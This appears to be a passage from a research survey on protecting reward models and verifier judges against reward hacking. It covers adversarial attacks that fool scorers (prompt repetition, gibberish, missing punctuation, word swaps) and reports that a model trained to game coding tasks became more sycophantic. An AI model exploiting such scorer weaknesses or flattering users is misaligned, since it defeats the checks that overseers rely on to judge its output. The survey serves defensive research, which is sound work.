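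A judge with a low false positive rate on fixed replies can still fail when models are trained against it. General-Verifier, another fine-tuned judge, accepted hardly any of Li and colleagues' new replies, but all five models they trained against it collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge made up an answer and approved it. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of replies. They think such tests may understate the risk, since a model's replies change as it learns, but nobody has directly measured by how much.

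### A separate label for failed answers

In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used failures from real systems. They collected 1.3 million replies from more than 50 models and found many that broke off abruptly, repeated themselves or refused to answer. They labelled these "Invalid", a third category alongside "Correct" and "Incorrect". Invalid replies make up about 7% of their test set. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o were noticeably worse at identifying invalid replies than correct or incorrect ones, and often missed repetition and truncation.

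CompassVerifier's training data also contain some manufactured examples. The developers made some by cutting out parts of long chains of reasoning. They made others from templates based on more than 20 types of mistakes, which they identified by having experts review 5,000 verdicts. Adding the template-based examples raised the 7B judge's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.4%. These figures cover all kinds of answers and count "Invalid" as "Incorrect", so they don't show whether the judge became better at rejecting degenerate output.

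Models trained with CompassVerifier as the judge did better on three mathematics tests than models trained with a rule-based program or other judges. Liu and colleagues argue that invalid replies need separate treatment because they are especially prone to reward hacking, but they report no attempt to exploit their judge. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the separate label for invalid replies does not change what the model learns. It could still help developers spot collapse early through a sudden rise in invalid replies, provided the judge recognises them.

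## Reward models trained on human preferences

A judge needs a reference answer, and a request for advice or a short story has none. For such requests, developers usually train a reward model on human preferences. A synthetic training example for this kind of model is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with the bad response labeled as worse. Because the label only ranks the two responses, developers don't have to decide whether a truncated response deserves a score of 5 or 25.

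The simplest recipe, used in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), resembles the one for MetricX and creates preference pairs by truncation, shuffling and mismatch. A reward model can also have subtler weaknesses, such as ignoring the prompt. People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted responses, so the model can predict many of their choices from length and formatting alone. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model that always picks the longer one is right 80% of the time.

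### Responses borrowed from other prompts

To break such shortcuts, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, reused responses that were already in the preference data. For each prompt, their script picks two other prompts at random and borrows both responses to each. It labels the new pairs by a simple rule:

| Pair | Label |
|---|---|
| One response to this prompt and one borrowed response | The response to this prompt wins |
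| Two borrowed responses | Tie |

The two original responses and four borrowed ones make eight pairs with a winner and six ties, so each original pair yields 14 new examples. In these pairs, a short answer about trains beats a long, well-formatted one about pancakes, and length no longer predicts the winner.

Good and bad examples also come from the same pool, so style doesn't reveal which is which. It can when a model writes the bad ones. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an image caption scorer that trained on model-written bad examples and learned to distinguish human authors from models. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, this learned distinction tended to make the scorer favour the wrong one.

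The labelling rule assumes that even the rejected response is better than a borrowed one, because it attempts to answer the prompt. This assumption fails when the prompt asks for something harmful and the rejected response complies. A borrowed refusal would then be the better answer, but the rule labels it as worse.

The RRM reward model takes both responses at once and gives the probability that one beats the other, so the target for a tie is 0.5. A reward model that scores each response separately needs a different loss, such as

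$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\bigr],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3. Ties thereby supply something that preference data otherwise lack, an approximate floor. All unrelated responses to a prompt should get the same score, below any real attempt.

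Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 preference pairs from existing collections and ran it on half of the new examples. They kept the examples where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which left about 1.7 million, roughly a third of those checked. Many of these were probably ties, since ordinary preference data do little to teach a model to predict them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on both the original and synthetic pairs.

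On RewardBench, a public test of choosing the better of two responses, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from safety questions and a "hard chat" category, where the worse response may be polished or answer a slightly different question. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) later retrained RRM on other preference data, with three base models and both types of reward model. The table compares accuracy in percent with and without the borrowed responses, with the original result in the first row.

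| Base model | Type | Overall, without | Overall, with | Hard chat, without | Hard chat, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (original) | Pairwise | 80.6 | 84.2 | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 63.6 | 71.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Separate scores | 79.1 | 83.5 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 52.9 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separate scores | 72.7 | 78.2 | 46.3 | 59.7 |
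| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Separate scores | 65.5 | 67.0 | 38.3 | 49.3 |

Scores on hard chat rose by between 7 and 14 points in all six new comparisons, and scores on reasoning fell in only one. Both teams include researchers from Google DeepMind, so the replication is not fully independent.

Srivastava and colleagues used RRM as a baseline for their method. In their method, a language model rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. The method also puts pairs of responses under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. It beat RRM overall in all six comparisons, though RRM did better on hard chat in three of them.

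RRM also improved results when the reward model chose the best of 64 responses. The chosen responses' length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 in automatic comparisons rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and their average length fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770. In another test, Liu and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. The ordinary reward model learned to favour responses with that phrase, but RRM favoured them less.

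### A model trained to find bad responses

An ordinary reward model can already reject most borrowed responses. When Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried them as attacks on 128 prompts, none succeeded. Their own method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that do fool the reward model. The attacking model learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

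$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is another reward model, both rescaled to have the same average and spread. $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that responses that $R_1$ scores below $T(x)$ always get a lower reward than those it scores above. Above the threshold, the attacking model gets the most reward for responses that $R_2$ scores very low, because $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12.

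The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the responses that score above $T(x)$ and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly, by more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
2. Pair each one, as the loser, with an ordinary response that scores above average.
3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human preferences and train the reward model again from scratch.
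4. Attack the new reward model and repeat.

After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

The labels depend on the second reward model being right when the two disagree. To test this, Bukharin and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05). Among responses from the attacking model, the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement was a fairly good sign of a bad response. The method still misses bad responses that both reward models score highly.

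The attacking model found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models of the time. Skywork-Gemma-27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron-70B gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-340B gave them to responses without punctuation. The table shows how often each judge confirmed that the reward model had given the higher score to the worse response.

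| Reward model under attack | Human judges (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Llama 405B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The four human judges rated only 50 responses per method, but the gap for Llama-Nemotron is too large to be due to chance. A language model judge can evidently miss most of the failures that people notice.

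Performance in later reinforcement learning was best with about 1,000 pairs of attack data and declined with more, probably because the attacking model's responses resemble each other. The search also starts from a chat model, so it may miss text that no chat model would write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) examines such non-linguistic text as another way to fool reward models. Two rounds of attacks followed by ordinary training took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary training alone.

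### A penalty for scoring higher

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses changes that take less compute and need no attacking model. It also applies them to two kinds of scorer used in search engines, retrievers and rerankers. A retriever turns a query and millions of passages into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A reranker then takes the query together with each of those passages and puts them in a better order.

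They compared five training methods:

| Training method | Change to the text | What the scorer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | Insert, delete or swap a character, or duplicate, delete or swap a word | Score the changed text no higher |
| Token swaps | Replace a token with one that the scorer's gradients predict will raise the score | Score the changed text no higher |
| Inserted sentences | Add an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages | Score the changed text no higher |
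| Embedding perturbations | Shift the vectors that represent the tokens slightly, in the direction that most increases the loss | Still rank the texts correctly |
| Paraphrases | Reword the text with a language model | Give both versions similar scores |

For edits, swaps and inserted sentences, the penalty is a squared hinge. With $y$ as the original response and $\tilde{y}$ as the changed one, it can be written as

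$$w \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; r_\theta(x,\tilde{y}) - r_\theta(x,y)\bigr)^2,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 2.0 and the changed copy 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If the copy scores 2.0 or less, the penalty is zero.

MetricX's developers assign a bad output a fixed score, and Amrhein and Sennrich subtracted a fixed amount for each wrong number. The hinge loss needs neither value. It penalizes the model only when the altered copy scores higher than the original, which is suitable whether deleting a word ruins the response or hardly affects it. The label is wrong only when the change improves the text, for instance by deleting a word that shouldn't be there.

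The hinge also provides a weaker training signal than a fixed label. A scorer that gives a damaged response the same score as the original has a penalty of zero, so nothing pushes the damaged response's score down. The penalty only makes it harder to raise a score by damaging the text. That suits a reward model under attack, but on its own it wouldn't fix the middling scores that MetricX-24 gives to empty translations.

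Embedding perturbations work differently because they change no words. If $e$ stands for the token vectors and $L$ for the ordinary ranking loss, training minimises

$$L(\theta; e) + L(\theta; e + \delta), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon,$$

where one gradient step chooses the shift $\delta$ to make the second loss larger. The limit $\epsilon$ plays the same role as $w$.

### Training on one manipulation and testing on another

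To test whether protection carries over, Tamber and colleagues trained each scorer with each method at low, medium and high strength, then attacked every version in several ways. Three of the attacks change a text step by step, using simple edits, token swaps, or word swaps suggested by a language model. They run for up to 512 steps, trying 256 changed versions at each step and keeping the best 16. An attack succeeds if it makes a reward model score the rejected response above the preferred one, or makes a search scorer rank an irrelevant passage first.

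The other two attacks insert text. The first adds an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeeds if the score rises by any amount. The second, used only for search, adds the query to an irrelevant passage to get it ranked first. None of the five training methods uses word swaps from a language model, so the word-swap attack tests every method on a kind of change not used in training.

The table gives the rank correlation between training strength and resistance to each attack, counting the original scorer as strength zero. For inserted text, the signs are the opposite of the published ones, so a positive number always means stronger training gave more protection.

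| Scorer | Attack | Simple edits | Token swaps | Embedding perturbations | Inserted text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Simple edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| | Token swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | Language-model word swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| | Inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| | Inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
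| Reranker | Simple edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| | Token swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| | Language-model word swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| | Inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| | Inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| | Token swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
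| | Language-model word swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| | Inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on simple edits carried over well to token swaps and word swaps in all three kinds of scorer, which is useful because simple edits take the least compute of the methods and need no access to gradients. Training rerankers on token swaps still protected them better against token swaps, which succeeded 88.3% of the time at medium strength, compared with 95.2% after training on simple edits.

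Protection against edits did not reliably extend to inserted text. Rerankers trained on simple edits became more vulnerable to inserted sentences. At low strength, the share of insertions that increased a passage's score rose from 21.1% to 28.9%.

In the opposite direction, training on inserted text made a reward model harder to fool with simple edits, an attack it hadn't been trained on, but didn't help a reranker. At medium strength, the average number of edits needed to fool the reward model rose from 98 to 163, while the number for the reranker fell slightly, from 122 to 112. Tamber and colleagues don't explain the difference.

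A correlation measures how consistently protection grows with training, but not how much protection results. Simple-edit training had a correlation of 0.67 with resistance to word swaps, but at medium strength those attacks still succeeded 96% of the time.

### How much protection the combined method gives

Tamber and colleagues then trained a scorer on everything except paraphrases, which had helped too little. For each text, the script picks one of the three visible changes at random, and the embedding perturbations apply throughout. The next table covers reward models with three billion parameters, tested on 100 prompts with three rejected responses each. It shows the percentage of successful attacks and, in brackets, the average number of steps, counting each failure as 512 steps. Accuracy is the average of two public benchmarks.

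| Training | Simple edits | Token swaps | Language-model word swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 (97.9) | 95.3 (93.8) | 99.3 (48.6) | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Simple edits, medium | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71.4) | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Token swaps, medium | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76.2) | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Embedding perturbations, medium | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (65.8) | 1.99 | 63.3 |
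| Inserted text, medium | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (73.5) | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Combined, medium | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83.1) | 0.03 | 62.9 |
| Token swaps, high | 30.3 (403) | 42.0 (382) | 89.7 (140) | 1.04 | 62.8 |

The combined method cut the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, but that of word swaps only from 99.3% to 97.0%. The word-swap attacks took longer, with the average number of swaps rising from 48.6 to 83.1, or from about 45 to about 70 excluding failed attacks. Accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

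The 97% figure may overstate the problem, since swapping 70 words can turn a bad response into a better one. In one published example, the swaps add several warnings against causing harm to a set of harmful instructions. No human checked whether the edited responses were still worse than the preferred ones.

Tamber and colleagues conclude that combining methods usually gives the strongest protection, which is true at medium strength. But training on token swaps alone at high strength, shown in the table's last row, protected the reward model better than combined training against all three kinds of edit, with almost the same accuracy. It was worse only against inserted sentences, which rarely succeeded even against the ordinary reward model. For this reward model, the strength of training may matter as much as the mix of methods.

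Ordinary training on more data may also help. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, with no adversarial training that the team knew of. Simple edits fooled its three-billion-parameter version 57.3% of the time, slightly less often than the combined method's reward model. But they fooled the eight-billion-parameter version 84.0% of the time.

These success rates also depend on how extensively the attacker searches. When Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever with a smaller search, high-strength training on simple edits appeared to cut successful attacks from 72% to 9%. With the full search, it cut them only from nearly 100% to 78%. A developer who ran only the smaller test would have thought the problem was nearly solved. This matters for reinforcement learning because a model may produce hundreds of thousands of responses.

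### Reinforcement learning with hardened reward models

Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can change a model. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its word probabilities have moved. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves less room for reward hacking.

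Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same size, at two values of $\beta$. They kept the starting model, the prompts and the training algorithm the same. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, then compared the resulting models' responses to 1,774 prompts. It was given each pair in both orders and scored the difference from −2 to 2.

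| Hardening | $\beta$ | Hardened version preferred (%) | Tie (%) | Ordinary version preferred (%) | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3 | 11.1 | 42.6 | +0.07 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1 | 14.0 | 39.9 | +0.10 |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5 | 11.0 | 42.5 | +0.07 |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8 | 15.3 | 38.9 | +0.10 |

The gains are statistically significant but modest. By comparison, reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model improved on the untrained model by 0.29 and 0.21.

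A hardened reward model might give better results only because it is more accurate. That could explain the result for medium hardening, where benchmark accuracy rose from 66.9% to 67.8%. But with high hardening, accuracy was 67.1%, almost the same as without hardening, and the gain in reinforcement learning was just as large. This suggests that resistance to manipulation helped apart from any gain in accuracy.

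The evidence that hardening reduces reward hacking is indirect. Models trained against the hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point and produced responses that Gemini judged slightly better. But Tamber and colleagues did not count degenerate outputs, and training against the ordinary reward model still improved on the starting model, so hardening had no collapse to prevent. Li and colleagues' experiment with answer-checking judges was more informative, because half of their unprotected runs on one dataset collapsed.

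Bukharin and colleagues trained until quality declined. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both as the model in training and as the base for the reward models, and trained all the reward models on the same human preferences. With an ordinary reward model, the model performed best after about 80 steps. Adv-RM kept it better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as the ordinary reward model did. RRM was a strong competitor, but training with Adv-RM was more stable. The two methods could be combined, since RRM adds borrowed responses and Adv-RM adds responses from an attack.

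Adv-RM mainly delayed the decline and did little to raise the peak. In a separate test that used a larger reward model to judge quality, its best result was only slightly better than that of ordinary training. A developer who can stop training at the peak would gain little from Adv-RM, but recognising the peak requires a trustworthy measure of quality.

Neither study had people judge the trained models. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama-Nemotron-70B reward model as judges, with 128 prompts. Their own attacks had fooled Llama-Nemotron, among other reward models, and Llama 405B had missed most of those attacks. All three judges could therefore miss some reward hacking, although their agreement makes a large error less likely. No independent replication of either reinforcement learning experiment had been found by early December 2026.

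### Editing the reward model instead

Some newer methods use bad examples without retraining the reward model on them. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change only its last layer, which turns a vector $h$ into a score $r = w^\top h$. They collect pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the worse response, and average the difference between the vectors of the worse and better ones. The result is a direction that represents whatever fooled the model. They do this for three or four types of failure and then change the weights to

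$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of $w$ that lies along those directions. With $\alpha = 1$, the score no longer responds to them. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, so their edited reward models penalise what they used to reward.

Most of the examples are legal questions. Two lawyers wrote or revised good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to include a deliberate flaw while keeping about the same length, and law students checked the results. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the good answer above the flawed one, averaged across the published results for eight reward models.

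| Version | Targeted failures (%) | Other failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 79.9 |
| Fine-tuned on bad examples | 69.6 | 82.1 |
| Edited | 86.2 | 80.9 |

Editing worked much better than fine-tuning on the failures it targeted, but slightly worse on the others. The paper states that editing improved performance on the other failures for all eight reward models, but its table shows a decline for three. On responses that answer a related but different prompt, a category neither method trained on, editing raised the average from 66.8% to 72.5%.

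The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, which had only about 157 bad examples, mixed with three or five times as many ordinary preferences. Adv-RM uses about 1,000, and Zhao and colleagues used 20,000 for their judge. Editing may be better when a developer has just discovered a failure and has few examples of it.

*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes repairing the trained language model rather than the reward model. It splits the reward into a part that reflects quality and a part that reflects hacking, then fine-tunes the language model to pursue the quality part or avoid the hacking part. HARVE does not test its edited reward models in reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether a language model trained with them would find new directions to exploit.

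## Why protection carries over in some cases and fails in others

Training on synthetic failures has protected some scorers against failures outside their training data, but not reliably. MetricX-24 made fewer errors on duplicated translations after training on other degenerate outputs, while rerankers trained on simple edits became easier to fool with inserted sentences. The outcome probably depends on whether the scorer learned to detect the fault that makes an output bad or the regular patterns left by the script that generated the examples, since detecting either can reduce training loss.

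### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a script truncates translations of the train sentence by cutting words from the end, as MetricX's script does. Every cut also removes the final full stop. The table shows an invented training set of four translations, plus two new translations, with scores from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). One rule gives a score of 20 to any text without a full stop, and the other gives 20 to any text with missing content.

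| Candidate | Label | Full-stop rule | Content rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Prague leaves at nine today. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Today's train for Prague departs at nine o'clock. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The train to Prague | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Today's train for | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The train leaves at nine today. | new | 0 | 20 |
| The train to Prague leaves at nine today | new | 20 | 0 |

Both rules fit all the training labels but give opposite results on every new translation. The full-stop rule accepts the one that omits the destination and rejects the one with a trivial flaw.

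A network can also learn a mixture. Let $m$ be 1 if content is missing, let $d$ be 1 if the full stop is missing, and let the score be $w_m m + w_d d$. Any two weights that add up to 20 fit the four examples. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount, because $m$ and $d$ are equal in every training example. Both weights end at 10, and the sentence without a destination scores 10 instead of 20. If the network represents the missing full stop three times as strongly, so that $d$ is 3 instead of 1, training ends with $w_m = 2$ and $w_d = 6$, and the same sentence scores only 2.

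Adding a complete translation that lacks only its full stop, labelled 0, resolves the ambiguity by forcing $w_d$ to 0 and $w_m$ to 20. MetricX-24's missing-punctuation examples are almost exactly this, with labels just above 0. The metric did not learn from them to penalise missing full stops, but they may have kept it from treating a missing full stop as a sign of truncation. It could still rely on other cues, such as the position of the cut.

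Pretraining affects which rule a network relies on. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes 20 tasks in which a surface feature and a linguistic one fit the training labels equally well. Versions of the language model RoBERTa learned to represent the linguistic features after little pretraining, but needed far more before they relied on those features over the surface ones. Only the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, did so with some regularity.

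### Distractors at the end of a paragraph

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) reports a case in which a network learned to recognize patterns left by the script that generated its training examples. Jia and Liang tested models that answer questions by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. To the end of each paragraph they added a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For a question about which division of ABC handles domestic television distribution, the distractor named a division of NBC that handles foreign distribution. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

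They then retrained one model, BiDAF, with distractors in its training data. They tested it on the same kind of distractor and on an altered kind, which came at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers.

| Test | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Same kind of distractor | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Altered distractor | 34.3 | 39.2 |

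Retraining seemed to solve the problem until Jia and Liang moved the distractor. They concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested the effect of position separately. They used a stronger model and included distractors in 20% of its training examples.

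| Position in training | F1, distractor at the end | F1, distractor at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| End | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

They also replaced the fixed fake answers with random answers of the right type. With both changes, the model scored 77.06 on Jia and Liang's altered distractors, compared with 46.85 under the original training method. Randomizing only the positions raised the score to 73.65, so position had been the main problem. The score on ordinary questions fell by about one point.

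Variation worked here because Wang and Bansal knew which cues to remove. Their tests still inserted a single sentence built by much the same rules, so the results don't show what would happen with another kind of attack. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that embedding perturbations improved accuracy on ordinary questions but added little resistance to Jia and Liang's distractors.

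### How narrow edits hide useful features

A narrow set of edits can also teach a model to neglect features that matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate this with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence mentions two children eating a pizza. The second says that two children are eating something, which is true, and an annotator makes it false by changing *eating* to *drinking*. The word *two* appears in both the true and the false version, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. A model trained on many such pairs may not learn to check numbers, and may accept a claim about three children.

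If a script creates a bad translation by cutting the end off *The train to Prague leaves at nine today*, the word *Prague* can appear in both the good version and the bad one. Truncated examples alone therefore don't train the scorer to check whether *Prague* is the right city.

Joshi and He prove that the harm can outweigh the benefit in a simple linear model. The input has some features that reliably indicate the label and others whose connection with it breaks down in new data. The edits change only some of the reliable features. Let $s$ be the share of the reliable signal that these make up, measured by the squared length of its mean vector. When both groups of features are equally informative in training and have unit variance, training on the edits gives a larger error than training without them if

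$$s < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77.$$

The exact threshold applies only to this model, but experiments with RoBERTa showed the same pattern. Each version was trained on 1,400 examples, half of which were edited copies in every row except the first. The table shows percent accuracy on different kinds of edits.

| Training data | Insertions | Deletions | Word replacements | Quantifiers | Negation |
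|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Word replacements | 68.6 | 61.8 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.4 | 70.2 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions carried over to deletions but reduced accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest category, carried over best. When Joshi and He added more kinds of edits while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose.

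In a second experiment, with yes-or-no questions, only 7% of the training data were edited examples. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all four other kinds of edits tested, in one case from 57% to 67%. The experiments differ in more than the share of edited examples, but a large amount of ordinary data probably keeps a model from neglecting other features. MetricX is closer to the second experiment, since human ratings make up most of its training data.

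Ordinary data can work as well as purpose-made examples, or better. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples improved generalisation no more than a similar number of new, unedited ones. Human ratings helped MetricX-24 recognise duplicates more than synthetic examples did. But raters almost never see empty lines, so ordinary data cannot replace synthetic examples there.

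### Recent attempts to teach the relation

Some newer methods for reward models try to separate surface cues from content. *DynaCF* (2026) uses rules to change surface cues in preferred responses while keeping their main content. Srivastava and colleagues give a similar reason for training on ties, in which two responses are paired with an unrelated question and labelled as equally good. If a reward model has learned to favour bullet points, it learns from the ties that bullet points deserve credit only when the content answers the question. Such synthetic examples work because they contain the cue without the quality that usually accompanies it.

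*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes training pairs in which the rejected response has a particular flaw, such as jargon or vagueness. Fine-tuning on these pairs brought reward models closer to human preferences on all five biases tested. But the pairs targeted those same five biases, so the result is not evidence that protection carries over to others.

A model could also look robust just by learning to agree with one generator's edits, if that generator made both the training and test examples. Google's test of MetricX-24 has this weakness. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) avoids it by using one image generator to make training examples and an independent one to test the classifier.

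Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that protection can carry over more widely. They train a detector to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal representations, and a detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Exploits also carried over, as a model trained to game coding tasks became more inclined to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), although it got no reward for that.

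### Rare misses and many candidates

Even a scorer that has mostly learned the right relation will miss some bad outputs. Whether this matters depends on how many candidates compete. Suppose 1% of a model's candidates are exploits and the scorer misses 1% of those. One candidate in 10,000 is then a missed exploit. If a missed exploit always wins, the chance that best-of-$n$ selects one is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.01)^n.$$

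| Candidates | Chance of selecting an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

If the scorer makes no other errors, it judges 99.99% of random candidates correctly in every row. That accuracy is excellent for ranking a few translations but of little use for choosing among 10,000.

The calculation assumes that candidates are independent, that the exploit rate and miss rate are the same for every prompt, and that a missed exploit outscores all genuine attempts. The assumption about prompts makes a large difference. If the scorer misses every exploit on 1% of prompts and none on the rest, best-of-16 still selects an exploit about 0.15% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so only 1% of the time, because the scorer catches every exploit on the other 99% of prompts however many candidates there are. The risk is also lower if missed exploits score well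 but below the best genuine attempt.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, replace the last assumption with a model of the scores. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if the scorer ranks correct answers above wrong ones more than half the time. For large $n$, accuracy depends on whether correct or wrong answers get more of the extremely high scores.

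For example, suppose scores follow bell curves and correct answers average 2 points more than wrong ones. One group has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1.5. Pairwise accuracy is 87% whichever group has the wider spread. If correct answers do, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ approaches 100% as $n$ grows. If wrong answers do, it eventually falls towards zero. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

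$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{2^2}{2\,(1.5-1)^2}\right) = e^8 \approx 3{,}000.$$

Two scorers with the same pairwise accuracy can thus behave in opposite ways under heavy selection. Yano and colleagues also assume independent candidates.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for reinforcement learning, a sufficiently low average error in the reward model guarantees good results even in the worst case. However, a reward model with a low error on its data can still produce a model that performs far below the best possible one, mainly because optimisation changes which outputs the reward model has to score.

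Training can make an exploit more frequent, which sampling alone does not do. If one reply in 10,000 contained a missed exploit, sampling eight replies to each of 30,000 questions would produce about 24 of them. If each round of training then doubled that rate, exploits would make up 41% of replies after 12 rounds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models on identical tasks with tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the one trained with reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the tasks substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.

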